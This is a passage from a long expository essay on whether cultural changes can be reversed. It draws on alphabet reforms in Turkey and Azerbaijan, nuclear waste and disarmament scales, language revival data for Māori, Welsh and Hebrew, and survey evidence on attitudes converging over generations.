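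Every group soon settled on a single name. Then some confederates working for the researchers all began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. The other players could not tell who the confederates were. The researchers ran the groups in five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other.

In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. Some players tried it and went back to the old one. In the groups with more confederates, a majority always adopted the new name. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players adopted it, and at 31% all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

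These results fit a simple model in which each player uses the name that partners have typed most often in the last dozen or so rounds. The model correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices. In simulations with 1,000 people, a committed minority of 24.1% made almost no difference, but one of 24.2% eventually converted everybody.

Centola and colleagues stress that the threshold of a quarter is not universal. If players remembered their last 100 rounds, the minority would have to be about 40%. If people liked the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% could bring it in. In the simulations, getting people to go back to the name they liked less took a minority of somewhat more than a quarter. The threshold for switching between the same two names could therefore be very different in each direction.

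The experiment is good evidence that conventions can tip, but it did not test whether they can tip back. The confederates stayed until the end, so we don't know what the other players would have done without them. In the model, the confederates' departure would change nothing once everyone remembered only the new name, and bringing back the old name would take a new committed minority. Real conventions may be harder to overturn than the one in the experiment, because the players had known their name only for the length of a game and had no reason to be attached to it, while most people have used their alphabet since childhood and are attached to it.

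### Two changes of alphabet

Turkey replaced the Arabic alphabet with a Latin one in 1928. Parliament passed the law on 1 November, newspapers had a month to switch, and from January 1929 publishers had to print new books in the new letters. Such a law works faster than a committed minority because everyone knows that everyone else has to switch.

When Turkey adopted the Latin alphabet by law in 1928, only about one person in ten could read, so relatively few had anything to unlearn. Today almost every adult in Turkey can read, and nearly all of them know only Latin letters. To go back, a government would have to not only repeal the law but also retrain tens of millions of people and reprint nearly a century of books. This is a clear case of hysteresis, and the success of Turkish schools has made it stronger.

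The cost, time and probability of a return differ greatly between individuals and the state. A history student can learn the old letters in a few months, although reading old texts takes longer because reformers also replaced many Arabic and Persian words. For the state, a return would be slow and extremely expensive but perhaps not impossible, since governments have changed alphabets before. The main obstacle is that hardly anyone wants to try. In 2014, a proposal to teach Ottoman Turkish more widely in secondary schools caused a national row, even though it would not have changed the alphabet used in public life.

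Azerbaijan returned to a Latin alphabet about sixty years after losing one. It had adopted Latin letters in the 1920s, and the Soviet authorities replaced them with Cyrillic around 1940. In December 1991, within months of the country declaring independence, parliament voted to restore a Latin alphabet. Newspapers and offices kept using a good deal of Cyrillic until a presidential decree made them switch by August 2001, about ten years after the vote.

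Azerbaijan's return to the Latin alphabet was delayed mostly because there was almost no chance that it would attempt one while Moscow controlled alphabet policy. After independence an attempt became very likely, and a state with its own schools and printing presses had a good chance of success. Restoring the Latin letters still took a law, a decade of teaching and a deadline. Older people had to learn to read their own language in different letters, and their grandchildren now find it harder to read books printed in the Soviet period.

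Azerbaijan's 1991 alphabet differs in several letters from the Latin alphabet it used in the 1930s. Azerbaijan has therefore returned if the target was a Latin alphabet, but not if it was the exact 1930s one. It has not gone back to the Arabic letters it used before the 1920s.

Estimating the odds from Azerbaijan alone would be a mistake, because Uzbekistan passed a similar law in 1993 and people there were still using both alphabets thirty years later.

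### Scales for climate, waste and weapons

Several fields already grade reversibility, although none uses all three measures in full. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the older climate definition, which depends on time alone. Dividing the recovery time by the time the change took turns this definition into a grade. If Azerbaijan took about a year to adopt Cyrillic and ten years to replace it, the ratio is ten. The older definition would class the change as irreversible, even though Azerbaijan has reversed it.

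The ratio also makes slow losses look mild. A dialect that fades over a century and needs another century to recover has a ratio of one. A slang word that disappears in a week and takes ten weeks to come back has a ratio of ten, but few people would consider it the greater loss. The newer definition from the IPCC avoids this problem, but its result depends on the chosen time scale.

Both definitions count only recovery through natural processes. The nearest equivalent in culture is a return that happens without a campaign, a budget or a law. That may be a reasonable test for hemlines, but it would have been a poor one for Azerbaijan's alphabet, which the government chose to bring back.

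The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has a scale that follows radioactive waste through six stages. The waste packages start in storage. Workers then place them in an underground cell, seal the cell, seal the surrounding zone and close the whole repository. In the last stage, in the distant future, the packages slowly decay. With each stage, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, while safety depends less on people keeping watch. The scale is a diagram without numbers, because costs vary with the design of the repository. It also doesn't include the probability that anyone will try to retrieve the waste.

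A craft can go through comparable stages, from a village full of weavers to a few elderly ones and finally a creel in a museum. But the managers of a repository decide when to seal each part, while nobody decides when the last weaver dies. The agency recommends that managers agree in advance on points at which to stop and reconsider. A village could similarly agree to reconsider when only ten weavers are left.

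Return may also be possible only for a limited time. A European research project listed on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, concluded that planning for retrieval makes sense for at most about 300 years. After that, people could no longer count on the packages being intact or on knowing their location and contents.

Some critics think the waste scale leaves out too much. Bergen (2016), in *Reversible Experiments*, argues that a technology is reversible only if people can both stop developing it and undo its unwanted effects. Bergen concludes that deep burial of waste meets neither condition. Governments would find it hard to change course because the technology's history has locked it in, and burial would make it harder to destroy the radioactivity if someone invented a way to do so. The agency's scale measures only how hard it would be to dig up a package. Even so, Bergen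 (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, agrees that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on context.

Reversing a cultural change also depends on being able to stop it first. Even excellent plans to teach handwriting again would be of little use to a school that could not stop buying the software that had replaced handwriting.

Disarmament experts come closest to describing the full profile of cost, time and probability. Cliff and colleagues borrow Sunstein's idea that what matters is how much a reversal would cost, and they place disarmament measures on a scale of cost and difficulty. A state that takes its warheads apart but stores their explosive cores can rebuild them fairly quickly. A state that has also diluted its enriched uranium and demolished the plants that made it would have to rebuild an industry. When North Korea disabled equipment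 at its Yongbyon nuclear site, the aim was to delay a restart by about a year. Cliff and colleagues consider that step hardly irreversible.

Mayhew and colleagues describe a later paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification that uses four criteria: the cost of rebuilding, its difficulty, the time it would take and the likelihood that others would detect it. Detection matters because other countries could then intervene, so in the profile it would lower the probability of success. A cultural return can also face opponents, and a government that announces a plan to change the alphabet gives them time to organise.

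Knowledge limits all of these measures. A contributor to New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* calls strict irreversibility a fiction, because anyone who rebuilds a bomb already knows that it can work. People who revive a craft have the same advantage, since they can see from a creel in a museum that one can be made. But the second attempt isn't always easier than the first, since the schoolteacher, unlike the weavers of 1900, had no buyers for baskets.

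Experts have had less success agreeing on where a scale should end. The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable". Mayhew and colleagues recount that, as early as the 1960s, member states wanted this test to include cost as well as technical feasibility. In 1989 a meeting of consultants tried to set specific criteria but could not agree on what "uneconomic to recover" meant in practice, or on how to allow for the widely varying amounts of plutonium in different kinds of waste. Two members of the agency's staff proposed criteria in 1991, but conceded that applying one set to every kind of waste would be unrealistic. Dialects, crafts and alphabets differ from one another at least as much, so a single cut-off for irreversible cultural change is unlikely to work any better.

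## Language revival as a test of the three measures

Linguists have graded the decline and recovery of languages for longer than anyone has graded those of crafts or customs. The best-known scale dates from 1991, when the American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman published *Reversing Language Shift*. Some governments also publish their spending on language revival and count speakers in their censuses, so a reversibility profile is more likely to have real figures for a language than for most other parts of culture.

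### A scale of transmission

At level 1 of Fishman's eight-level scale, people use a language in government, education and mass media throughout a country. At level 8, its only remaining speakers are grandparents. A declining language falls out of use in some settings before it loses speakers. As people stop needing it at work or in the market, parents may decide that another language will serve their children better and speak that one at home.

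In *Assessing Endangerment* (2010), Lewis and Simons expanded Fishman's scale to 13 levels. They found his version least detailed at the bottom, where people trying to revive a language most need detail. They split levels 6 and 8 each in two, and added level 0 for international languages and levels 9 and 10 for languages with no speakers left. They also described the lower levels twice, once for languages in decline and once for languages being revived.

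| Level | In decline | In revival |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Vigorous: all generations speak it and children learn it first | Vigorous: all children learn it at home |
| 6b | Threatened: all generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on | Re-established: some of a third generation of children learn it at home |
| 7 | Shifting: parents speak it to each other but not to their children | Revitalized: a second generation learns it from parents who learned it at home |
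| 8a | Moribund: only grandparents still speak it actively | Reawakened: children learn it in the community and in some homes |
| 8b | Nearly extinct: a few old people know it but rarely get to use it | Reintroduced: adults of parenting age rebuild it for everyday use |
| 9 | Dormant: a community values it as heritage, but nobody can really speak it | Rediscovered: adults take it up as a symbol of identity |
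| 10 | Extinct: nobody identifies with it any longer | (none) |

Fishman considered transmission between generations the most important factor, which makes the drop from 6b to 7 the critical one. Until then, children learn the language at home because their parents speak it to them anyway. After that, somebody has to organise and usually pay for the teaching, and it is hard to match the exposure a home provides. Three hours of school lessons a week add up to 120 hours in a forty-week year. A toddler who is awake at home for twelve hours a day spends that long around the language in ten days.

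At level 7, the loss is still fairly simple to repair because most parents grew up with the language and could start using it with their children right away. They can do this only until they are too old to have children. At 8a, someone has to bring toddlers and grandparents together, as Māori communities in New Zealand did from 1982 in preschools called *kōhanga reo*, or language nests. At level 9, adults have to learn the language from records before they can teach it to anyone.

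Levels 9 and 10 both describe languages without speakers, and differ only in whether a community still regards the language as its own. This difference affects how likely people are to attempt a revival more than how likely the attempt is to succeed. Lewis and Simons recount that Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, introduced the category "dormant" after members of ethnic groups wrote in to object to "extinct". According to *Language endangerment*, some communities prefer "sleeping", partly because revival programmes have shown that such languages can regain speakers.

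The scale also contains a kind of hysteresis. A single generation of parents can take a language from 6b to 7 by speaking another language at home, but returning to 6b requires a third successive generation of children to be learning it at home. If the first generation starts learning today, and parents are on average 27 when their children are born, the third will arrive in about 54 years. More money could bring in more families, but it could hardly shorten that time.

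The scale does not measure the cost of a recovery or its odds of success. Two dormant languages may both be at level 9 even though one has a dictionary, a translated Bible and two hundred hours of tape, and the other has only a list of forty words that a missionary wrote down. A language with 300 potential learners can also share a level with one that has three million.

Researchers have used the scale mainly to forecast losses. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* projects numbers of first-language speakers in 2060 and 2100, assuming that nobody intervenes. *Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada's Indigenous languages* simulates speakers' births, parenthood and deaths until 2101, and assumes that children learn these languages only from their parents. These forecasts are useful for estimating what happens without a revival,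 but they can't show how likely a revival is to work because they leave out classes and language nests.

### What governments spend

*A Global Perspective on Costing Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Bliss, 2018) compares annual government spending on reviving Indigenous languages in ten countries. The figures are in Canadian dollars.

| Country | Per Indigenous person | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
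| Spain | 1,329.77 | 58.37 |
| Norway | 783.38 | 8.14 |
| Scotland | 526.45 | 8.45 |
| New Zealand | 267.06 | 40.25 |
| Wales | 108.85 | 19.58 |
| Brazil | 47.83 | 0.20 |
| Sweden | 29.03 | 0.09 |
| Australia | 18.82 | 0.51 |
| United States | 5.64 | 0.14 |
| Mexico | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The ranking depends on whether spending is divided by the number of Indigenous people or the number of residents. Norway ranks second per Indigenous person but only fifth per resident, because Sami people are a small share of its population. The figures also come from various years between 2010 and 2018, Bliss did not adjust them for inflation, and the Swedish figure is probably too low.

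Estimates of spending on a language also depend on what they include. Bliss's figure for New Zealand works out at roughly C$190 million a year. In September 2026 the country's Māori development minister spoke of an investment approaching NZ$50 million, but this was that year's money for Māori broadcasting and related initiatives, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Parade kicks off Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2026).

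Even perfect figures of this kind would show only what governments spend, which may differ greatly from what reviving a language costs. Mexico spends nine cents per person, but reviving its 68 Indigenous languages could cost far more. Daniel J. Brant & Associates' *Revitalizing First Nations Languages* (2022), a costing for Canada's Assembly of First Nations, bases its estimates on what communities need. The consultants interviewed twelve language organisations and got accounts from six, but concluded that the accounts were a poor guide because the organisations relied on volunteers and paid very low salaries. So they listed the programmes a community would need, building on earlier work by Bliss and Miles Creed, and priced each one with properly paid staff. The price depended on the community's size and its language's level on the 13-level scale.

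Writing systems, dictionaries, digital archives and other documentation would cost about C$213 million a year if each of 624 First Nations communities did the work alone. Regional centres could do it for about C$62 million. This comparison seems to overstate the saving slightly, since the communities share only about 70 languages and few people would propose 624 separate efforts. Still, it shows that some costs arise once per language and others once per village, so a language spoken in thirty villages is cheaper to document per speaker than one spoken in a single village. The costing excludes schools and universities, which would add a great deal, and doesn't include an estimate of the chance that the money would produce fluent speakers.

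Economists measure a policy's cost-effectiveness by dividing its cost by what it achieves. In *Language Revitalisation Policy*, written for the New Zealand Treasury, Grin and Vaillancourt (1998) assessed the cost and effectiveness of two policies in Wales, one in the Basque Country and one in Ireland, and applied the lessons to Māori. The difficulty is deciding what to count as a result, because a policy that produces many beginners may produce hardly any fluent speakers.

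A later forecast for New Zealand, *He Ara Poutama mō te reo Māori* (Nicholson Consulting & Kōtātā Insight, 2021), simulates everyone in the country year by year, using data on how people with similar families, schools and neighbours have progressed in the language. It projects that an extra 7,500 children a year in Māori-medium schools, which teach through Māori, would add 30,400 fluent speakers by 2040, while an extra 30,000 a year learning Māori in ordinary schools would add 1,100. Per child, Māori-medium schools would produce about 110 times as many fluent speakers as ordinary schools, but only about 12 times as many people who can hold a conversation.

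Ordinary lessons would therefore have to be extremely cheap to match Māori-medium schooling as a way of producing fluent speakers. Since the children have to go to school anyway, the relevant cost of a Māori-medium place is only the extra cost over an ordinary one. In the same forecast, an extra 5,000 families a year in community immersion programmes would produce 46,000 more fluent speakers, the largest gain of the three.

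### A forecast of extinction

The Māori language, *te reo Māori*, is also the subject of the best-known attempt to calculate whether a revival will succeed. *Kia Kaua Te Reo E Rite Ki Te Moa, Ka Ngaro* (Barrett-Walker, Plank and colleagues, 2020) sorts a population into classes by how well people speak a language, from little or no ability to proficiency. People move up a class by learning, and the language loses speakers when they die. The rates of movement between classes determine whether the proficient group grows or shrinks in the long run.

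A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a language has 50,000 proficient speakers, of whom 2% die each year, and newly proficient learners equal 1.5% of the existing speakers. Then:

speakers next year = speakers this year × (1 + 0.015 − 0.02)

The number of speakers falls by half a per cent a year. If the learning rate rose to 2.5%, the number would grow by half a per cent a year. A small change in the learning rate therefore changes the long-run forecast from extinction to recovery. Even at the current rate of decline, the number of speakers would take nearly 140 years to halve, so a forecast of extinction may be correct about the direction while there are still several generations in which to change it.

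Barrett-Walker and colleagues estimated their model's learning rates from data on Wales, and the model predicted that Welsh would thrive. They then adapted it to New Zealand, where most Māori speakers belong to an Indigenous minority, and took the starting numbers from the census. They concluded that Māori was on a path towards extinction at current learning rates. Even Welsh learning rates would not save it in the population as a whole, because it was starting with too few speakers.

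The model also led them to the awkward recommendation that teachers concentrate on Māori families and communities until the language was secure there, and only then teach more widely. Newshub's *Māori language likely doomed, despite recent uptick in speakers* (2020) quotes their warning that trying to teach as many other New Zealanders as possible would spread a limited pool of teachers too thinly.

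Waatea News' *Effort needed to maintain reo revival* (2020) reported that other specialists in the language thought the forecast too pessimistic. The share of Māori under 24 who could speak the language fell from 21% to 16% between 2001 and 2013, which fits the forecast, but the specialists had some reason to doubt it because the 2018 census had already found a rise in the total number of speakers.

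### What the newer counts show

By 2023 that total had reached 213,849, the highest on record, according to the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025) from Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the government's Māori Language Commission. It had fallen from 160,527 in 2001 to 148,395 in 2013. But the 2023 total was 4.3% of New Zealand's population, the same share as in 2001.

The share of Māori who speak the language has fallen, from 24.8% in 2001 to 20.5% in 2023. Between 2013 and 2023 the number of Māori who speak it grew by 45%, but the census percentages imply that the Māori population grew by about 48%. So most of the increase reflects population growth rather than Māori becoming more likely to speak the language. The language is hardly recovering, though so far it is not on a path to extinction.

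*Saved from extinction?* (Miller, 2024) offered a more hopeful forecast, but some of its data were uncertain. Miller fitted a new model to several surveys and suggested that the language could be recovering. One encouraging sign was that the share of people who spoke Māori at least fairly well rose from 6.1% in 2018 to 7.9% in 2021 in one survey. However, the pandemic had cut the 2021 sample from the usual 12,000 or so to 3,484, and New Zealand's statistics agency advised caution in comparing that year with others. In 2023 the share was back at 6.2%. Miller's other evidence included a 93% rise in enrolments on tertiary courses over ten years. By December 2025, when Victoria University of Wellington's *A 2040 vision for te reo Māori* (2025) described the work, the model showed encouraging growth in basic speakers but slower growth in fluent ones.

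The evidence about homes, which matters most on Fishman's account, is mixed. The share of Māori adults who called Māori the main language of their home fell from 2.6% in 2013 to 1.8% in 2018, and the share of preschool children in Māori-medium centres fell from 7% in 2002 to 4.9% in 2023. Yet Lane (2023) found that the youngest generation in the surveys made up most of the first-language speakers. Elsewhere Lane argues that at least four surveys point to a resurgence in transmission between generations, which is largely undetected by questions about conversational ability. The declines and the resurgence can both be real if a small group of committed families is raising native speakers while many other households use less Māori. On the revival side of the 13-level scale, such families might be at level 7 while most of their neighbours are at 8a.

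New Zealand's official goals for 2040 include one million people who can talk about basic things in Māori, and 150,000 Māori aged 15 and over who use it as much as English. A 2023 forecast that the commission cites shows the country coming close to the first goal, but fewer than 69,000 people meeting the second. In 2040, a government could meet the first goal and declare that the language had returned while it was still in danger at home.

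Wales has been a harder test for the 2020 model. According to Welsh Government census figures, the number of Welsh speakers fell from 922,100 in 1921 to a low of about 503,500 in 1981, rose until 2001 and has declined since. In 2021 there were 538,300, or 17.8% of the population aged three and over, the lowest share recorded in any census. The loss of about 23,700 speakers in the ten years to 2021 is worrying because Welsh was the model's success story, though one census can't refute a long-term forecast, and more than half of Welsh speakers were under 33.

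Some of the disagreement is about measurement, since StatsWales' *Welsh language* notes that surveys have usually produced higher estimates than the census. The rest comes from assumptions. *Geographical modelling of language decline* simulates the geographical retreat of Welsh. If the model's bias is weak, the boundary between the languages stabilises and Welsh survives behind it, but with a stronger bias Welsh keeps shrinking towards Anglesey and the Llŷn peninsula in the north-west. The bias that best matched the historical data was one of the stronger ones.

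A reversibility profile needs a probability of return, but the New Zealand and Welsh forecasts each give only the path that follows from a set of assumptions. Researchers could get closer to a probability by running such a model thousands of times, with learning rates drawn from the plausible range, and counting how often it reached, say, 150,000 regular users by 2060. They would then repeat this for several budgets. The 2021 simulation is the best starting point because it already estimates the effect of adding particular programmes.

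They would also have to model the supply of teachers. The head of the Māori Language Commission told Te Ao Māori News in 2026 that a shortage of teachers was one of the biggest barriers to growth. New teachers take years to become fluent and qualify, so extra money would raise the chance of a return within five years only a little, and the chance within thirty years much more.

### Four revivals side by side

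The table compares Māori and Welsh with Hebrew, the most famous revival, and with Wampanoag, which a community in Massachusetts has brought back from documents. The starting levels are approximate. The costs are Bliss's annual figures, in Canadian dollars per Indigenous person, not the total cost of each revival.

| Language | Starting level | Years | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9, but widely read and used in prayer | About 67, from 1881 to 1948 | No reliable estimate | National language with over 8 million speakers |
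| Māori | 7 to 8a, depending on the district | 54 so far, from 1972 | 267 | 213,849 speakers in 2023, a falling share of Māori |
| Welsh | About 6b at its low point in 1981 | 40, to the 2021 census | 109 | About 7% more speakers than in 1981, a record low share |
| Wampanoag | 9, with no speakers for over a century | 33 so far, from 1993 | 5.64 for all US languages | A small group of speakers, including children |

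Going by these four cases, a language's starting level is a poor guide to how far its revival will get. Hebrew began near the bottom of the scale and went to the top, while Welsh began much higher and has barely moved. Level 9 is a misleading description of Hebrew in 1881, since many Jewish men could read it and scholars wrote books in it. Jewish immigrants to Palestine also had many different mother tongues and needed a common language. In Wales, everyone who might learn Welsh can already speak to their neighbours in English.

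Bliss considers the cost of reviving Hebrew hard to estimate. The revival began with Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who raised his children in Hebrew and persuaded a few other families to do the same, and there is no record of what it costs a household to change its language. Bliss says the revival began to flourish only with Israeli independence in 1948. This seems too late, as Hebrew had been an official language of British-ruled Palestine since 1922 and a generation of children had grown up speaking it. The state did help it spread, partly by making other languages less attractive. Bliss reports that other languages indigenous to Israel have become increasingly endangered for lack of support, so the revival of Hebrew also contributed to their decline.

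The revival of Wampanoag shows how much of a language can be recovered from documents. The language had gone unspoken since the nineteenth century. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began reviving it in 1993. She studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked from a Bible printed in Wampanoag in 1663, along with deeds and letters that Wampanoag people had written themselves. Related languages that were still spoken helped fill gaps in sound and vocabulary. Baird's daughter became the first native speaker in several generations. The revival depended on an unusually rich written record and a community that wanted the language back.

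### Whether revived Hebrew is still Hebrew

The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that Israelis speak a new hybrid language, descended from both Hebrew and Yiddish with contributions from several others, and prefers to call it "Israeli". Most of the early revivalists had grown up speaking Yiddish. On Zuckermann's account, they could deliberately replace their vocabulary, but they carried over habits of pronunciation, sentence structure and idiom that they barely noticed. The everyday greeting *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", follows a Yiddish expression.

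Other linguists reply that the verb system and most of the basic vocabulary come from older Hebrew, and that all languages borrow and change. English speakers cannot read *Beowulf* without training, but nobody concludes that English died and a hybrid replaced it.

Zuckermann's account of how modern Hebrew formed is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether Hebrew has returned. It has if the target is a language that children learn at home and that gives them a head start with the ancient texts, but not if the target is the speech of ancient Judea. Even an unbroken chain of speakers might not have met that second target. Aramaic, a close relative of Hebrew, never stopped being spoken, and its modern varieties are very different from the ancient ones. A fair tolerance would allow Hebrew about as much change as it would have gone through in seventeen centuries of daily use. Nobody knows how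 much that is, but judging by Aramaic, it is probably a lot.

### The revivals nobody writes about

Hebrew, Māori and Welsh appear in almost every discussion of language revival because their revivals have gone comparatively well. *Can Te Reo Māori Survive the 21st Century?* (2022) compares this focus on successful cases to the advice economists once gave poor countries to copy the steps of those that had grown rich. A country's geography, history and economy affect whether the same steps work there. New Zealand could copy Welsh schools, but it could not start with as many speakers as Wales had when those schools opened.

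The cost data have a similar bias. Bliss cites a count of 2,464 endangered languages in 160 countries, but could compare only ten of those countries, chosen because they had revival policies and usable budgets. Ethiopia and Bolivia also have policies, but Bliss left them out because their spending data were missing or unreliable. Any average of the ten would therefore exaggerate how much governments usually do.

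The revival of Irish has had nearly all the support that money and law can provide. The state has supported the language since independence in 1922 and has taught it to almost every schoolchild. In the 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 said they spoke it every day outside the education system. The revival is one of the great successes if measured by how many people say they can speak the language, but Irish is still a small minority language in daily use.

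For dormant languages, the estimated success rate of revival depends almost entirely on how many failed attempts people know about. If Hebrew were the only one of ten serious attempts to produce a national language, the rate would be 10%. With two hundred attempts, it would be 0.5%. Small revivals often leave little trace when they fail, so a proper estimate would require researchers to follow attempts from the year they began, including those as small as an evening class that closed because its only teacher moved away.

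## The speed and direction of change in historical data

Following revival attempts from the start would take decades. Most estimates of how cultures change come instead from data collected for other purposes, such as household surveys, scanned books and databases of past societies. These data can show the speed of a change and its direction, meaning whether changes of that kind usually go one way. Both are useful for estimating the chances of a return, though it is easy to read too much into direction.

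### How fast East Germans came to agree with West Germans

East Germans lived under communism from 1945 until reunification in 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) treat this as a natural experiment on attitudes to the state. They argue that people on either side of the later border were much alike before 1945, with almost identical average incomes, and that the Allies divided the country for reasons unrelated to what those people wanted. If so, differences in attitudes after 1990 come mostly from living under different systems.

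In 1997 and 2002 a large household survey asked Germans who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. After allowing for income, education and other personal circumstances, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that in 1997 people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to say this was only or mostly the state's job. By 2002 the gaps had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace, they would close some 20 to 40 years after reunification.

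Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the full sample with people who had answered in both years, and concluded that about two-thirds of the narrowing between East and West came from individuals changing their minds. The other third came from older people dying and younger ones taking their place in the survey. Migration may explain part of the original difference, since about 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been keener on the state to begin with. But a difference that came only from who stayed should not shrink as the same individuals get used to a new system.

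This split affects how fast attitudes can change. People can change their minds within a few years, but governments cannot speed up the replacement of one generation by the next. Older East Germans also had a wider gap to close with West Germans. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, East Germans were 21 to 49 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, compared with 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975.

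The gap narrowed partly because West Germans became more favourable to the state on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002. Anyone using West German attitudes as the target for East Germans would therefore have to specify the year.

### Turning a gap into a half-life

The estimate of 20 to 40 years assumes that a gap loses the same number of points every year. It may be more realistic to assume that it loses the same proportion, since the people who are easiest to persuade probably change first. The speed can then be given as a half-life, which is the time the gap takes to shrink by half:

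half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(gap at the start ÷ gap at the end)

Here t is the number of years between the two measurements. Suppose the gap on one question was 16 points in 1997 and 12 points in 2002, which is within the range that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found. The half-life is 5 × 0.693 ÷ 0.288, or about 12 years. If the gap kept shrinking by four points every five years, it would vanish in 2017. With a half-life of 12 years, it would still be about 5 points in 2017 and would never reach zero.

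Estimating how long a reversal takes requires both a half-life and a tolerance, the remaining gap that counts as close enough. With a half-life of about 12 years, a gap of 16 points takes about 36 years to shrink to a tolerance of 2 points, or about 24 years to shrink to a tolerance of 4.

The survey repeated the questions in 2017, and the gaps had mostly narrowed more slowly than either method would have predicted. The gap on security for the sick was about 11.3 points in 2002 and 9.8 points in 2017, which gives a half-life of 73 years. People surveyed since 1997 had, on average, hardly moved closer together after 2002, so most of the further narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones. Only the gap on support for the unemployed was on course to close soon, by about 2025. New generations may not close the other gaps completely, since among adults born in the 1990s, those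 with a parent from the East were more likely to favour state support for families and the old.

A half-life estimated from two surveys five years apart describes those five years reasonably well, but it is a poor forecast of the next fifteen.

### Which attitudes fade in immigrant families

Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, studied a longer period and many more attitudes among Americans whose ancestors came from Britain, Ireland, Germany, Italy, Poland, Scandinavia or Mexico. Nobody has surveyed the same families for a century, so they built a substitute from answers to a national survey between 1978 and 2014. The sequence starts with immigrants born around 1900, continues with immigrants' American-born children from a cohort born 25 years later, and ends with a fourth generation born from 1967 onwards.

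For each of 24 attitudes, Giavazzi and colleagues measured how far each group was from the American norm. They defined the norm as the average view of people whose families had come from Europe at least four generations earlier. They then counted the groups whose distance from the norm had at least halved.

| Attitudes | Halved by the second generation | Halved by the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
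| Cooperation, such as trust in others | 33% | 81% |
| Family | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Abortion | about 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behaviour | about 43% | 43% |
| Role of government | about 43% | 43% |

Since the generations are 25 years apart, a gap that has halved by the second generation has a half-life of 25 years or less. A gap that has halved by the fourth generation has a half-life of 75 years or less, if it shrank steadily.

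Giavazzi and colleagues describe attitudes to cooperation as slow to change at first, but these attitudes may have changed at a steady, moderate speed. With a half-life of 50 years, 71% of a gap would be left after 25 years and 35% after 75, so the attitudes would fail the test in the second generation and pass it in the fourth without speeding up.

Attitudes to government, by contrast, changed somewhat in the first two generations and then hardly at all, much as East German attitudes to the state levelled off after 2002. In both cases, a forecaster who assumed a constant half-life would have expected too much change, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

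Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that people adopt the majority's attitudes sooner when doing so helps them deal with the majority. Trusting strangers is useful in business, while a distinctive view of premarital sex does little harm at work, and parents may care a great deal about passing it on. The results for gender fit this explanation, since views on whether a working mother can have a warm relationship with her children moved towards the norm faster than views on whether women are suited to politics. However, the study compared only seven groups, so a single group could change the result for any one attitude by 14 percentage points. The survey also included few immigrants from the earliest cohort.

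For these families, approaching the American norm meant losing an attitude from the old country, so the half-lives measure how quickly they lost it. These figures give some idea of how long a grandchild could still learn the old view from a relative who holds it. They cannot be used to estimate how long the view would take to return, because a change with hysteresis can be much slower in one direction than in the other.

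The speed of change also depends on what researchers measure. In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) studied social complexity using Seshat, a database of past societies. Their measure combined features such as a society's size, its layers of administration and its use of writing and money. They aligned the histories of 23 regions and found that the main period of growth typically lasted about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of its start and end.

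### What it means for a change to have a direction

Statistical irreversibility is the degree to which a recorded sequence of changes is more probable forwards than backwards. It is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

Σ = ln[P(recorded path) ÷ P(same path in reverse)]

Each probability is conditional on the first state of its path. The recorded order is more probable than the reverse order if Σ is positive, equally probable if Σ is zero, and less probable if Σ is negative.

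In a hypothetical region, each village either sings an old harvest song at its yearly festival or leaves it out. A village that sang it last year has a 20% chance of dropping it this year, while a village that left it out last year has a 2% chance of taking it up again. Over four years, one village sang the song in the first two and left it out in the last two.

- Forwards, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.157.
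- Backwards (silent, silent, sung, sung), it is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0157.

The recorded order is ten times as probable as the reverse, so Σ = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The years without change cancel out, so only the 20% and the 2% affect the score. A village that began without the song and took it up would score −2.3. One that dropped the song and later took it up again would score zero, because its path ended where it began.

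Statistical irreversibility compares the chance of a change with the chance of its reversal, so it does not show how large either chance is. In this region, the yearly chance is 20% that a village drops the song and 2% that a silent village takes it up again. These chances give a score of 2.3, and a silent village has a 55% chance of singing the song again at some point in the next forty years. If both yearly chances were a hundred times smaller, at 0.2% and 0.02%, the score would still be 2.3 because the ratio would still be ten, but the chance of the village singing the song again within forty years would be less than 1%.

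### Countries, regions and words

Most cultural data consist of measurements that go up and down, rather than two states. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, fitted a model that has two parts. One is the drift, the average change from a given starting point. The other is random variation around that average. In the simplest case, the score for one step is:

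step score = drift × recorded change ÷ random variation

Random variation here means half the variance that chance adds each year. With a drift of 0.1 a year, random variation of 0.05 and a recorded change of 0.2, the score is 0.4. The recorded change is then about 1.5 times as probable as its reverse. A change of the same size against the drift would score −0.4.

Bae and colleagues applied this to three datasets:

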